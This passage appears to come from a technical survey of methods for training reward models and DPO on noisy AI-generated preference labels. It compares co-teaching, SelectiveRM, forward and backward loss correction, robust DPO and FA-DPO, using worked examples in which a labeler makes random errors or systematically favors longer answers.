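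*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) added 20% and 40% label noise to SST-2, a set of sentences labeled as positive or negative. The losses of right and wrong labels coincided during training, so the paper concludes that a fixed loss threshold is inappropriate. This experiment is closer to the preference setting than the image results are, since it uses text with two classes. An owner should therefore check how well the losses separate before relying on any cutoff, including log 2.

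### Co-teaching

A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it keeps a wrong label, it trains on that label, the loss falls, and it is more likely to keep the label in the next round. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this loop with two networks, f and g, which have the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each mini-batch:

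1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network selects the share R(T) of the batch on which its own loss is smallest.
3. f updates its weights on the examples that g selected, and g updates on those that f selected.

T is the number of the current epoch, and the keep rate follows the schedule

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T / Tₖ, 1).

The networks use nearly all the data at first, when they have not yet memorized errors, and drop more of it as the risk of memorization grows. With τ = 0.2 and Tₖ = 10, they keep 90% of each batch in epoch 5 and 80% from epoch 10 on.

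Han and colleagues set τ to the true noise rate, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. When the rate is unknown, they suggest inferring it from validation data. For AI preference labels, the rate can be estimated from the trusted sample. Their networks trained for 200 epochs, but reward models often train for only one or two, so the schedule would have to count updates instead of epochs.

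The original experiments used images with artificial label errors. Under "next class" noise, a wrong label is always the class that follows the true one. Under "any class" noise, it is equally likely to be any class except the true one. The version of MentorNet that Han and colleagues tested selects examples by small loss with a single network.

| Dataset and noise | Standard training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
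|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45% next class | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, 50% any class | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, 20% any class | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% next class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% next class | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

These are test accuracies averaged over the last ten epochs. Most of the gain on MNIST comes from selection, since MentorNet achieves most of it with one network. On MNIST, the second network adds about 7 points under the hardest noise and much less under the other noise settings. At 20% noise, which is closer to the error rate of a good AI labeler, a loss-correction method beat co-teaching on both MNIST (98.8%) and CIFAR-10 (84.6% against 82.3%).

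This table also understates how well standard training can do, because 200 epochs gave it time to memorize the errors. Gui and colleagues compared methods at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, standard training reached 86.6% and co-teaching 80.6%. Tests of selection on a reward model should therefore include early stopping as a baseline.

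In Han and colleagues' tests on MNIST, co-teaching was most accurate with τ set above the actual noise rate. With 45% next-class noise, accuracy was only 66.7% with τ at half the noise rate, 97.9% at 1.25 times the rate, and 69.5% at 1.5 times. With 20% noise, the best setting they tried was 1.5 times the rate, which gave 99.4%. Dropping too few examples left wrong labels in the training data, but dropping somewhat too many did little harm, probably because MNIST has thousands of similar images of each digit. Preference data has less of that redundancy, so an owner who drops extra pairs could easily lose a whole kind of pair.

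Using two networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each keeps 20% of the wrong labels, which is 40 of the 200 in World A. If their mistakes are independent, they both keep the same 8, or 4%. Of the 40 wrong labels that f selects for g, g would reject 32. Although g still trains on those 32, it does not pass them back to f, so f avoids training on most of its own mistakes, at least until g has learned them too. If the networks make identical mistakes, they both keep the same 40, and co-teaching works no better than one network. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they both keep the same 24, or 12%.

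Two networks with different starting weights make different mistakes on isolated label errors, but their mistakes differ much less when the errors follow a pattern that is easy to learn. In World B, both networks can learn to score longer answers higher, and then each keeps all 200 wrong labels. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network are likely to differ even less.

More disagreement between the networks is not always better. Song and colleagues describe two successors to co-teaching: Co-teaching+, which updates on examples where the networks disagree, and JoCoR, which adds a loss term that pulls their predictions together. In Gui and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, JoCoR was more accurate than Co-teaching+ in all eight noise settings. All eight used artificial errors that did not depend on the image, so the result may not carry over to errors that both networks are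 prone to learn.

### What selection leaves in the running example

The outcome of selection depends on what the student has learned by the end of the warm-up. The table below compares a student that has learned which answers are better with one that has learned only to prefer longer answers. In both cases, the owner keeps the pairs where the student agrees with the label.

| World | What the student has learned | Pairs kept | Labels right | Label picks longer |
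|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quality | 800 | 100% | 80% |
| A | Length | 680 | 94% | 100% |
| B | Quality | 800 | 100% | 100% |
| B | Length | 1,000 | 80% | 100% |

In World B, every label has a low loss once the student has learned the length rule, so the cutoff at log 2 removes nothing. If the owner still drops 200 pairs, the choice depends on tiny differences in loss that may be unrelated to labeling errors. Dropping 200 pairs at random would remove about 40 wrong labels and 160 right ones, leaving accuracy at 80%.

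Even a perfect filter does not solve the problem in World B. Suppose the student identifies all 200 wrong labels and the owner drops them. The 800 remaining labels are all right, but the longer answer wins in every pair, so "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the better answer" both fit the filtered data perfectly. Training on that data therefore does not favor the quality rule over the length rule, even though the length rule is wrong on a fifth of new pairs.

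Dropping pairs cannot supply the missing evidence, which is a set of pairs in which the shorter answer wins. Flipping the 200 wrong labels would supply it, but the same flips would ruin the data in World C, which has the same labels.

Selection can even damage World A, where the errors are random. A student that has learned only length keeps the 680 labels that favor the longer answer and rejects the other 320, half of which are right. The labels it keeps are 94% accurate, but length now predicts all of them, so the dataset has the same flaw as World B.

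As a partial remedy, Gui and colleagues suggest ranking examples separately within each given label, by average loss over training. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise between similar classes, when both methods kept the same share of examples, co-teaching's selection was 90.6% clean and theirs was 95.0%. For shuffled preference pairs, ranking the "first" and "second" labels separately would change little, because the two are interchangeable. The owner would do better to rank labels that favor the longer answer separately from those that favor the shorter one.

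Gui and colleagues also recommend keeping slightly less than the estimated clean share. If η is the error rate in a group, their usual setting keeps a share equal to the larger of 1 − 1.2η and 0.8(1 − η), before an adjustment for class balance. In World A, 40 of the 680 labels for the longer answer are wrong, so the rule keeps 632 of the 680. Of the 320 labels for the shorter answer, 160 are wrong, so it keeps 128 of the 320. The shorter answer still wins in 17% of the kept pairs. This works only if the student can predict quality well enough to rank the pairs within each group. It doesn't help in World B, where no label favors the shorter answer.

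Selection therefore works when the student's early guesses follow quality rather than length, and when the labels include enough correct examples of the shorter answer winning. The owner can check both conditions by leaving the 200 trusted pairs out of the warm-up, then applying the cutoff to them with their AI labels and counting how many of the 40 known errors are kept. The student rejects nearly all 40 in World A, where it follows quality, but keeps all of them in World B, where it follows length.

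The owner should also compare how often the longer answer wins among the kept pairs with how often the checkers pick it. In the example, the checkers pick the longer answer 80% of the time, so a rate of 100% among the kept pairs means the filter has removed the evidence against the length rule.

### Selection methods for preference data

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) adapts co-teaching to robotics, training simulated robot arms from comparisons between short clips of their movements. It uses three reward models that differ in their starting weights and the order of their data. The first selects small-loss pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each selects 60% of the batch, whatever the actual error rate.

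When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random on a hammering task, filtering raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. Out of every 100 pairs, the models kept about 48 of the 60 correct labels and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Although the filter let through about 30% of the errors, the robot still learned better than without it. Cyclic selection also worked better than training each model on its own selections, which supports using several networks when the errors are random.

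TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task, which are used to train the robot's policy directly and not to judge the labels. On a button-pressing task with 40% of labels flipped, training without protection against noise failed completely. Cyclic selection alone raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Much of TREND's headline performance therefore depends on the demonstrations, which provide correct information that doesn't come from the preference labels.

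Huang and colleagues also tested TREND on real AI labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, a 2024 model that compared images of the robot. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. Ordinary training on them succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. This is encouraging because the errors were the model's own, not injected at random. But the result covers one task, and it doesn't show whether the errors followed a pattern that a reward model could learn. On the hammering and button-pressing tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

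SelectiveRM, the method that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes, replaces the ranking by loss with a comparison between similar examples. It scores single responses instead of pairs. Optimal transport is a way to match two distributions at the lowest total cost, and here it matches the given labels to the reward model's predictions. For N examples:

1. A pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, converts each prompt and response into a vector zᵢ.
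2. The reward model predicts a score r̂ⱼ for each example.
3. The cost of matching the label rᵢ of example i to the prediction for example j is Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ), where ℓ is the loss. A match is cheap when the two texts are similar and the prediction fits the label.
4. Each label and each prediction has a weight of 1/N. A solver finds the cheapest matching that uses only a share κ of the total weight, and leaves the rest unmatched.
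5. The reward model trains on the matched labels, weighted by how much of each the solver used.

SelectiveRM would be exactly small-loss selection if the solver could match each label only to its own example's prediction. The distance would then be zero, the cost would be the ordinary loss, and the solver would keep the share κ of examples with the lowest loss. Because SelectiveRM also allows matches between examples, it drops a label when no similar response has both a prediction that fits the label and unmatched weight.

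In the main experiments, ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and SelectiveRM reduced it to 0.057. Co-teaching improved on ordinary training only slightly. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from selection, meaning dropping part of the data. A version that dropped data but ignored the similarity between texts reached 0.062, while one that used similarity but had to match every label reached 0.072.

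The effect on a language model trained with these rewards was smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT, another benchmark.

The SelectiveRM paper criticizes earlier methods for treating noise as homogeneous, but its experiments flip labels at fixed rates, 20% in each direction in the main tests. This is uniform or class-conditional noise, so the results do not show how SelectiveRM handles systematic errors that depend on the response.

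SelectiveRM assumes that right labels agree with the labels of similar examples more than wrong labels do. The paper acknowledges that this may fail when the errors resemble a systematic pattern in the clean data, which matters for World B. A labeler that favors length produces such errors. If all long responses receive good labels, a good label on a bad long response agrees with the labels of similar responses.

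The choice of κ has the same weakness. Performance was best when κ was close to one minus the error rate, and the paper sets κ by running Cleanlab and subtracting the flagged share from one. Cleanlab flags nothing in World B, so κ would be 1 there and SelectiveRM would drop no labels. An owner with a trusted sample could set κ to 0.8 instead. The solver would then have to leave out a fifth of the labels, but it would still have no information about which fifth is wrong.

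## Correcting the loss with a single error rate

Loss correction keeps every pair and changes the loss so that the effects of the wrong labels cancel on average. It needs only the share of labels that are wrong, whereas selection tries to identify which ones are. An owner whose audit found a 20% error rate could apply loss correction immediately, with a few extra lines of code.

### The unbiased loss

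Let m be the labeled winner's score minus the other response's score. The ordinary log loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), and reversing the label changes it to ℓ(−m). The corrected loss is aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m), with the numbers a and b chosen so that its average on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss's average on correct labels.

Take a pair where the student scores the better response d points above the worse one. With probability 1 − ρ the label is right and m = d. With probability ρ it is wrong and m = −d. The average corrected loss is therefore

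[(1 − ρ)a + ρb] ℓ(d) + [ρa + (1 − ρ)b] ℓ(−d).

This equals ℓ(d) for every d only if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) and b = −ρ/(1 − 2ρ). The owner doesn't know ρ exactly, so write ε for the rate that goes into the formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived a more general form of this loss that allows a different flip rate for each class. Their proof assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that the learner knows the rates, but they tuned the rates by cross-validation in their experiments.

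In World A, with ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the given label minus 0.33 times the loss on the reversed label. Suppose the student scores the better answer one point higher in every pair.

| Labels in World A | Pairs | Plain loss per pair | Corrected loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 0.313 | −0.020 |
| Wrong | 200 | 1.313 | 1.647 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.513 | 0.313 |

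The corrected average is 0.313, which is what the plain loss would be if all 1,000 labels were right. The two also match within the pairs where the longer answer is better and within the pairs where the shorter one is, because World A's labeler flips 20% of the labels in each group.

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the formula simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). In World A that is the plain loss minus a third of the gap, so the correction adds a constant pull toward the labeled winner. The pull applies even when the label is wrong, but right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one, so on balance it favors the better answer and offsets the effect of the wrong labels.

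The correction mostly restores the size of the gaps between answers, because plain training already tends to get their order right under uniform noise. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, the true gap is 1. After 20% of the labels flip, about 64% favor that answer, and the plain loss learns a gap of 0.57. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, acknowledge that a flexible network with enough data should not need correction to classify well, but they expect correction to help when data are limited.

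### Backward and forward correction

Patrini and colleagues call the unbiased loss backward correction, because it undoes the errors. It multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T, the table of flip probabilities. For World A, T has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, so its inverse has 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.33 elsewhere, the same coefficients as before.

Forward correction leaves the labels alone and adds the errors to the student's prediction. The student gives the labeled winner a probability σ(m) of being better. A labeler with error rate ε would then write that label with probability

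(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m),

and the loss is minus the log of this. With m = 1 and ε = 0.2 the probability is 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. The student can be certain about a pair and still expect a fifth of such labels to go the other way.

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. With unlimited data, the student that minimizes the corrected loss also minimizes the loss on clean labels, but the two losses may differ for any other student. Forward correction still usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that inverting T causes numerical problems, or that the backward loss is harder to optimize.

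Both corrections need T. The owner can get it by checking some labels by hand, a route that a later section covers in detail. Patrini and colleagues also estimate it from the noisy labels alone:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the example that the network is most confident belongs to it.
3. Use the network's predicted label probabilities for that example as the row of T for that class.

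This requires a network that accurately predicts the probabilities of the noisy labels, and at least one "perfect example" of each class, meaning one whose true class is certain. In World A, the network's highest predicted probability is 0.8, so the estimated error rate is 0.2. Preference data may have no perfect examples. If people split 90 to 10 on even the clearest pair in World A, 74% of its labels favor the better answer and the estimate rises to 0.26. In World B, the estimate is 0, for the same reason that Cleanlab flags nothing there.

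The paper's largest gains come when one class has its labels flipped more often than the other, which doesn't happen with shuffled preference pairs. On movie reviews labeled positive or negative, the researchers flipped 40% of one class and 5% of the other. A recurrent network reached 71.4% accuracy with the plain loss and 84.7% with forward correction. When they flipped 10% of each class, it reached 85.2% with the plain loss and 85.0% with forward correction. Only uneven flips move the point at which the network should switch from one class to the other. On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%.

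### Conservative and robust DPO

Preference training has its own versions of these losses. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m). This is label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a soft label of 1 − ε, or 0.8 for every labeled winner when ε is 0.2. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the unbiased loss to DPO. The resulting loss, robust DPO, has a minus sign where the conservative loss has a plus, and it divides by 1 − 2ε. The two losses are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the plus-sign formula under robust DPO's name, so an owner should check the sign in any implementation.

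The sign matters because the two losses change the gradient in opposite directions. The table shows how strongly one label pulls the gap toward the labeled winner when ε = 0.2. A negative number means the label pulls the gap toward the labeled loser.

| Current gap m in favor of the labeled winner | Plain | Conservative | Robust (backward) | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
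| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The conservative loss subtracts ε from the plain pull. It widens the gap only up to 1.39, where the student gives the labeled winner a probability of 0.8, and narrows any larger gap. This limits overconfidence but doesn't correct for the label errors. On World A pairs with a clear winner, plain training settles at a gap of 1.39 and conservative training at 0.75, so the conservative loss further shrinks gaps that the noise has already shrunk.

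The robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every pull, including the pull of wrong labels. At a gap of zero in World A, the right labels contribute 0.8 × 0.83 and the wrong labels contribute 0.2 × 0.83 in the opposite direction. The net pull is 0.5, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.3 for the plain loss and 0.18 for the conservative loss.

Forward correction is the only one of the four that gives almost no weight to a label when the student confidently predicts the opposite. It also gives the exact likelihood of the labels when the error rate is known. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) points out that the conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact one, by Jensen's inequality.

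Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for robust DPO under uniform noise with a known rate below one half. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on k parameters (up to normalization), and training pairs that cover the feature space well. The error in the learned parameters is then at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) √(k/n)

for n pairs. To reach a given accuracy, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. By this measure, World A's 1,000 pairs are worth about 360 clean ones.

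The loss was tested by training GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and 40% of the labels were flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for the conservative version and 0.99 for the robust version, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. In a second test, each loss was used to train a separate reward model, and a policy was then trained on that model's scores. The average reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

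On real human comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset, plain DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 46% over its starting point, conservative DPO by 39% and robust DPO by 51%. However, the researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO on part of the test set, then used the same value for conservative DPO.

### Symmetric losses, which need no rate

Some losses tolerate uniform noise without any estimate of ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K for every m. With flip rate ρ, its average on a pair is

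(1 − ρ)ℓ(d) + ρℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(d) + ρK.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for the two possible labels sum to a constant, label noise only scales the clean loss and adds a constant. The same student then minimizes both the clean and noisy losses, as long as the error rate ρ is below one half. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is symmetric, unlike the log loss. It equals the probability that the student gives to the labeled loser, so it sums to 1 over the two possible labels.

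In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply symmetric losses to preference training. They prove that, with unlimited data, the best reward model under a symmetric loss ranks responses correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to improve on its starting point. But the size of the reward gap no longer reflects how much people agree. The sigmoid loss, for example, always falls as the gap widens in the majority's favor, so training pushes a pair that people split 55 to 45 toward as large a gap as a unanimous one.

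With the sigmoid loss, the student also learns slowly from the pairs it has most wrong. At m = −3, the gradient's magnitude is only 0.05. This protects the student from wrong labels, but a student that starts with a confident mistake may never correct it. Patrini and colleagues found that the loss plateaued too early on images, and they had to add a normalization layer to make it usable.

### Results at artificial flip rates

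*ROPO* and other robust methods assume that noise does serious harm. *ROPO* (2024) reports that preference data from both human and AI annotators typically contains 20–40% noise, and cites evidence that a 10% increase in noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. In more recent experiments, the damage varies a lot. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested the forward-correction loss minus a constant. Like Nishimori and colleagues, they trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on HH data with randomly flipped labels.

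| Study | Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Plain DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| | Conservative | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| | Robust | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| | Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Plain DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| | Conservative | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| | Robust | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
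| | Forward | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

GPT-4o mini judged these win rates in the first study, and GPT-5 judged them in the second. The opponents also differ, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

The conservative loss does little in both studies, but the results for robust DPO differ. With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO beat plain DPO by almost 15 points in Wang and colleagues' study and by 0.1 in Nishimori and colleagues' study, where it was given the true error rate. Part of the difference may arise because Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, while Nishimori and colleagues used the same DPO temperature for all methods and made one pass over 20,000 pairs. Robust DPO also beat plain DPO on Wang and colleagues' summary data with no added flips (85.9% against 72.2%). The original labels do contain errors, but robust DPO's extra pull toward labeled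 winners might help for reasons unrelated to noise.

For separate reward models, forward correction has the best evidence. Wang and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 20 responses and averaged the win rates over two datasets and three flip rates. With Llama 3.2 3B, forward correction averaged 79.4%, while the plain, conservative and robust losses all averaged between 75.5% and 75.7%.

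They also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI, without flipping any labels themselves. Forward correction raised the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% for Llama and from 54.3% to 64.6% for Qwen. The robust loss helped Qwen by a similar amount but lowered Llama's win rate to 63.6%. This test is the closest to the owner's situation, but GPT-5 was again the judge. If GPT-5 shares some of the labeler's biases, a model that learned those biases would also score well.

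How long the student trains probably matters as much as the loss. Nishimori and colleagues also trained small networks for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of digit images, where the correct choice was the larger digit. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 73.9% under the plain loss and from 91.2% to 85.6% under the sigmoid loss. One pass of language-model training gives the model much less time to memorize errors, which fits the small drops in their half of the table.

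*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning rewards from an imperfect checker that marks answers right or wrong. The checker's errors shrink the learning signal, multiplying it by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Correcting for this shrinkage raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in math and 1.5 in code.

### A single rate in World B

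The audited error rate in World B is also 20%, so the owner would again set ε = 0.2. But all the errors fall on the 200 pairs where the shorter answer is better, and every one of those pairs is mislabeled. When the student scores both answers in such a pair equally, the plain loss pulls it toward the longer answer with a strength of 0.5 and the robust loss with a strength of 0.83, or 1.67 times as hard. Once the student scores the longer answer 3 points higher, the robust loss pulls eight times as hard as the plain one.

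However, the errors now cancel only between different kinds of pairs. Suppose that in every pair, one student scores the better answer 3 points higher and another scores the longer answer 3 points higher.

| Student in World B | Loss with all labels right | Corrected loss on the actual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prefers the longer answer | 0.65 | −0.95 |

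The corrected loss is accurate for the student that follows quality, because that student's gap is the same size on both kinds of pairs. For the student that follows length, the gap agrees with the true label on 800 pairs and disagrees on 200. This student's corrected loss is far too low, so training selects the wrong student.

The other losses also push the model toward the longer answer, but less strongly. At a gap of zero, the strength is 0.3 for the conservative and forward losses and 0.25 for the sigmoid loss. The direction is the same for any ε below one half and reverses on every pair for any ε above it, which would correct the 200 wrong labels but also flip the 800 right ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes this criticism of conservative and robust DPO and proposes a separate rate for each pair, which the next section discusses.

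Single-rate methods can still work under instance-dependent noise if the labeler is right more often than wrong on every kind of pair. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove this for symmetric losses in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Apart from a constant, the clean loss equals the noisy loss with each pair weighted by 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)), where ρ(x) is the error rate on pair x. Positive weights don't change which student is best if the student is flexible enough. If 40% of labels are wrong on hard pairs and 5% on easy ones, the weights are 5 and 1.1. In World B, the proof doesn't apply because the weight is −1 on the 200 pairs with wrong labels.

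Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for forward correction, where ε need only be at least as high as the highest flip rate. Both their claim and Nishimori and colleagues' theorem require every flip rate to be below one half. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of a noisy annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. Their theorem doesn't cover this annotator, because the annotator is wrong on every pair where GPT-3.5 gave the better answer.

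### Failures and how they show in training

After checking 200 pairs, the owner estimates that the error rate is between 14.5% and 25.5%. In World A, where the true rate is 20%, backward and forward correction would turn a true gap of 1 into 0.82 if the owner assumed 14.5%, or 1.28 if the owner assumed 25.5%. The answers stay in the right order either way, so a small mistake in the rate is tolerable.

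Overstating the error rate is riskier with the robust loss than with forward correction. At ε = 0.255, the robust loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows on pairs where more than about 91% of people agree. Forward correction pushes toward the same large gaps, but its loss levels off. Wang and colleagues prove that an overstated rate is harmless with forward correction, but they assume the better answer always wins in clean data. If people disagree, setting ε to 0.4 in World A would push a pair with a 70–30 split toward as large a gap as a pair on which everyone agrees.

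The owner can detect an overstated rate by computing the robust loss on held-out pairs with their noisy labels. The average should estimate an ordinary log loss, which can't be negative, so an average clearly below zero means either that ε is too high or that the student can predict the errors. World B's length-following student would average −0.95. An understated rate is harder to notice because it only leaves the gaps too small. On trusted pairs, the student would then be right more often than its probabilities imply.

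The robust loss has high variance. For a pair with gap d, its standard deviation is |d|√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε) when ε is correct. At d = 1 this is 0.67 for a 20% error rate, 2.4 for 40% and 5.0 for 45%, while the clean loss being estimated is 0.31. Averaging over a batch of 256 pairs reduces the 5.0 to 0.31, so the typical error in a batch's loss is still as large as the loss. The loss and gradients would jump from batch to batch, and runs with different random seeds would produce noticeably different students. Dropping the division by 1 − 2ε reduces the noise but shrinks the signal by the same factor.

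**Negative losses.** A slightly negative loss on a single pair is normal, as the −0.020 in World A shows. But the robust loss has no lower limit. If a pair resembles no other, no opposing label offsets its effect, and a student that can memorize the pair will keep widening the gap. At m = 10 and ε = 0.2, the loss is −3.3, whether the label is right or wrong. Signs of this problem are a training loss that falls below zero and keeps falling, steadily growing gaps, and a held-out loss that stops improving. The guarantees from Natarajan and colleagues and from Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming limits on the loss or on the size of the parameters. In practice, the owner can stop training early, penalize large gaps, or switch to forward correction.

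Forward correction can't produce a negative loss, but it can still overfit. *Label Noise* (2023) observes that noise sets a floor on the average loss a model can reach without fitting the errors, and proposes keeping the training loss from falling below it. With 20% uniform noise the floor is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50, or higher if people also disagree among themselves. In World A, a training loss below 0.50 means that the student has begun to memorize individual errors. A loss clearly below 0.50 on held-out pairs suggests instead that the errors are predictable, as in the audit's held-out test. In World B the held-out loss would approach 0.22.

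## Estimating a separate error rate for each pair

A single error rate fails in World B because all the errors fall on one kind of pair. The obvious fix is to give each pair its own rate ε(x), close to 0 where the labeler is reliable and higher where it isn't. The corrected losses work as before, with ε(x) in place of ε. But ε(x) is hard to estimate, and every method for doing so needs an extra assumption or extra data.

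### Why noisy labels are not enough

World B and World C have the same labels, although the labeler errs on a fifth of the pairs in one and on none in the other. The ambiguity grows if the error rate can also depend on which answer is better. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example that also applies to preferences. Suppose 70% of the labels on some kind of pair favor answer A. It could be that A is always better and the labeler errs 30% of the time, or that A is better 70% of the time and the labeler errs on 10% of those pairs and on 23.3% of the rest.

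There are three unknowns (how often A is better, and the two error rates) but only one observed number. With three independent labels per pair, we could observe how often zero, one, two or three labels favor A. Those four shares sum to one, so they give three numbers. This is the intuition behind the theorem that three informative labels are enough, though asking the same AI three times doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

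Borrowing labels from similar examples costs less than labeling each example three times. If an example and its two nearest neighbors have the same true label and the same error rates, their three labels can be treated as three labels of one example. Liu and colleagues cite image experiments in which more than 99% of examples shared a true label with both neighbors when the similarity measure was based on clean labels, and roughly 80% when it was based on noisy ones. Preference pairs may do worse, since a small factual error can change which response is better without changing the text much.

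### Predicting the rate from features of the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that the error rate is a simple function of a few measurable features. Its method, FA-DPO, uses forward correction with a separate rate for each pair:

loss = −log[(1 − ε(x))σ(m) + ε(x)σ(−m)], where ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀).

Here m is again the labeled winner's score minus the loser's, h(x) is a list of features, and w and w₀ are weights the method learns. The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model, and of their DPO scores.

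Training has three steps:

1. Train the language model briefly with plain DPO.
2. Hold the language model fixed and adjust w and w₀ to lower the loss.
3. Hold the rates fixed and train the language model on the corrected loss, then return to step 2.

When the two scores are equal, a label pulls the gap toward its winner with a strength of 0.5 − ε(x). A pair with an error rate of 0.5 therefore has no effect at that point, and a pair with a higher rate pulls the gap toward the labeled loser. At a rate of 1, the loss is −log σ(−m), which is plain DPO on the reversed label.

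However, the guarantees for FA-DPO are circular. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that the loss leads to the right language model if the error rates are correct, and that the rates converge quickly to the right values if the language model already predicts true preferences correctly. Neither result covers training that starts with both the rates and the language model wrong. The loss is also unchanged if every prediction p becomes 1 − p and every rate ε becomes 1 − ε, so a model with all its preferences backwards can fit the data equally well. The solution that training reaches depends on what the model learns in step 1.

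That first step, the warm-up, made a large difference in the paper's tests. With 20% of the labels flipped in HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH data, accuracy was 77–85% without the warm-up and 97–99% with it. The main comparison used Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often its DPO scores ordered held-out pairs correctly.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
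|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| | 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy hardly falls as the share of flipped labels grows, and it also outperforms plain DPO on larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B reached 78.9% accuracy with FA-DPO and 65.0% with plain DPO. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with plain DPO.

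But the test suits the method very well. To choose which labels to flip, the researchers used a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Still, the errors followed a rule much like the one FA-DPO fits, and a real labeler's errors may not.

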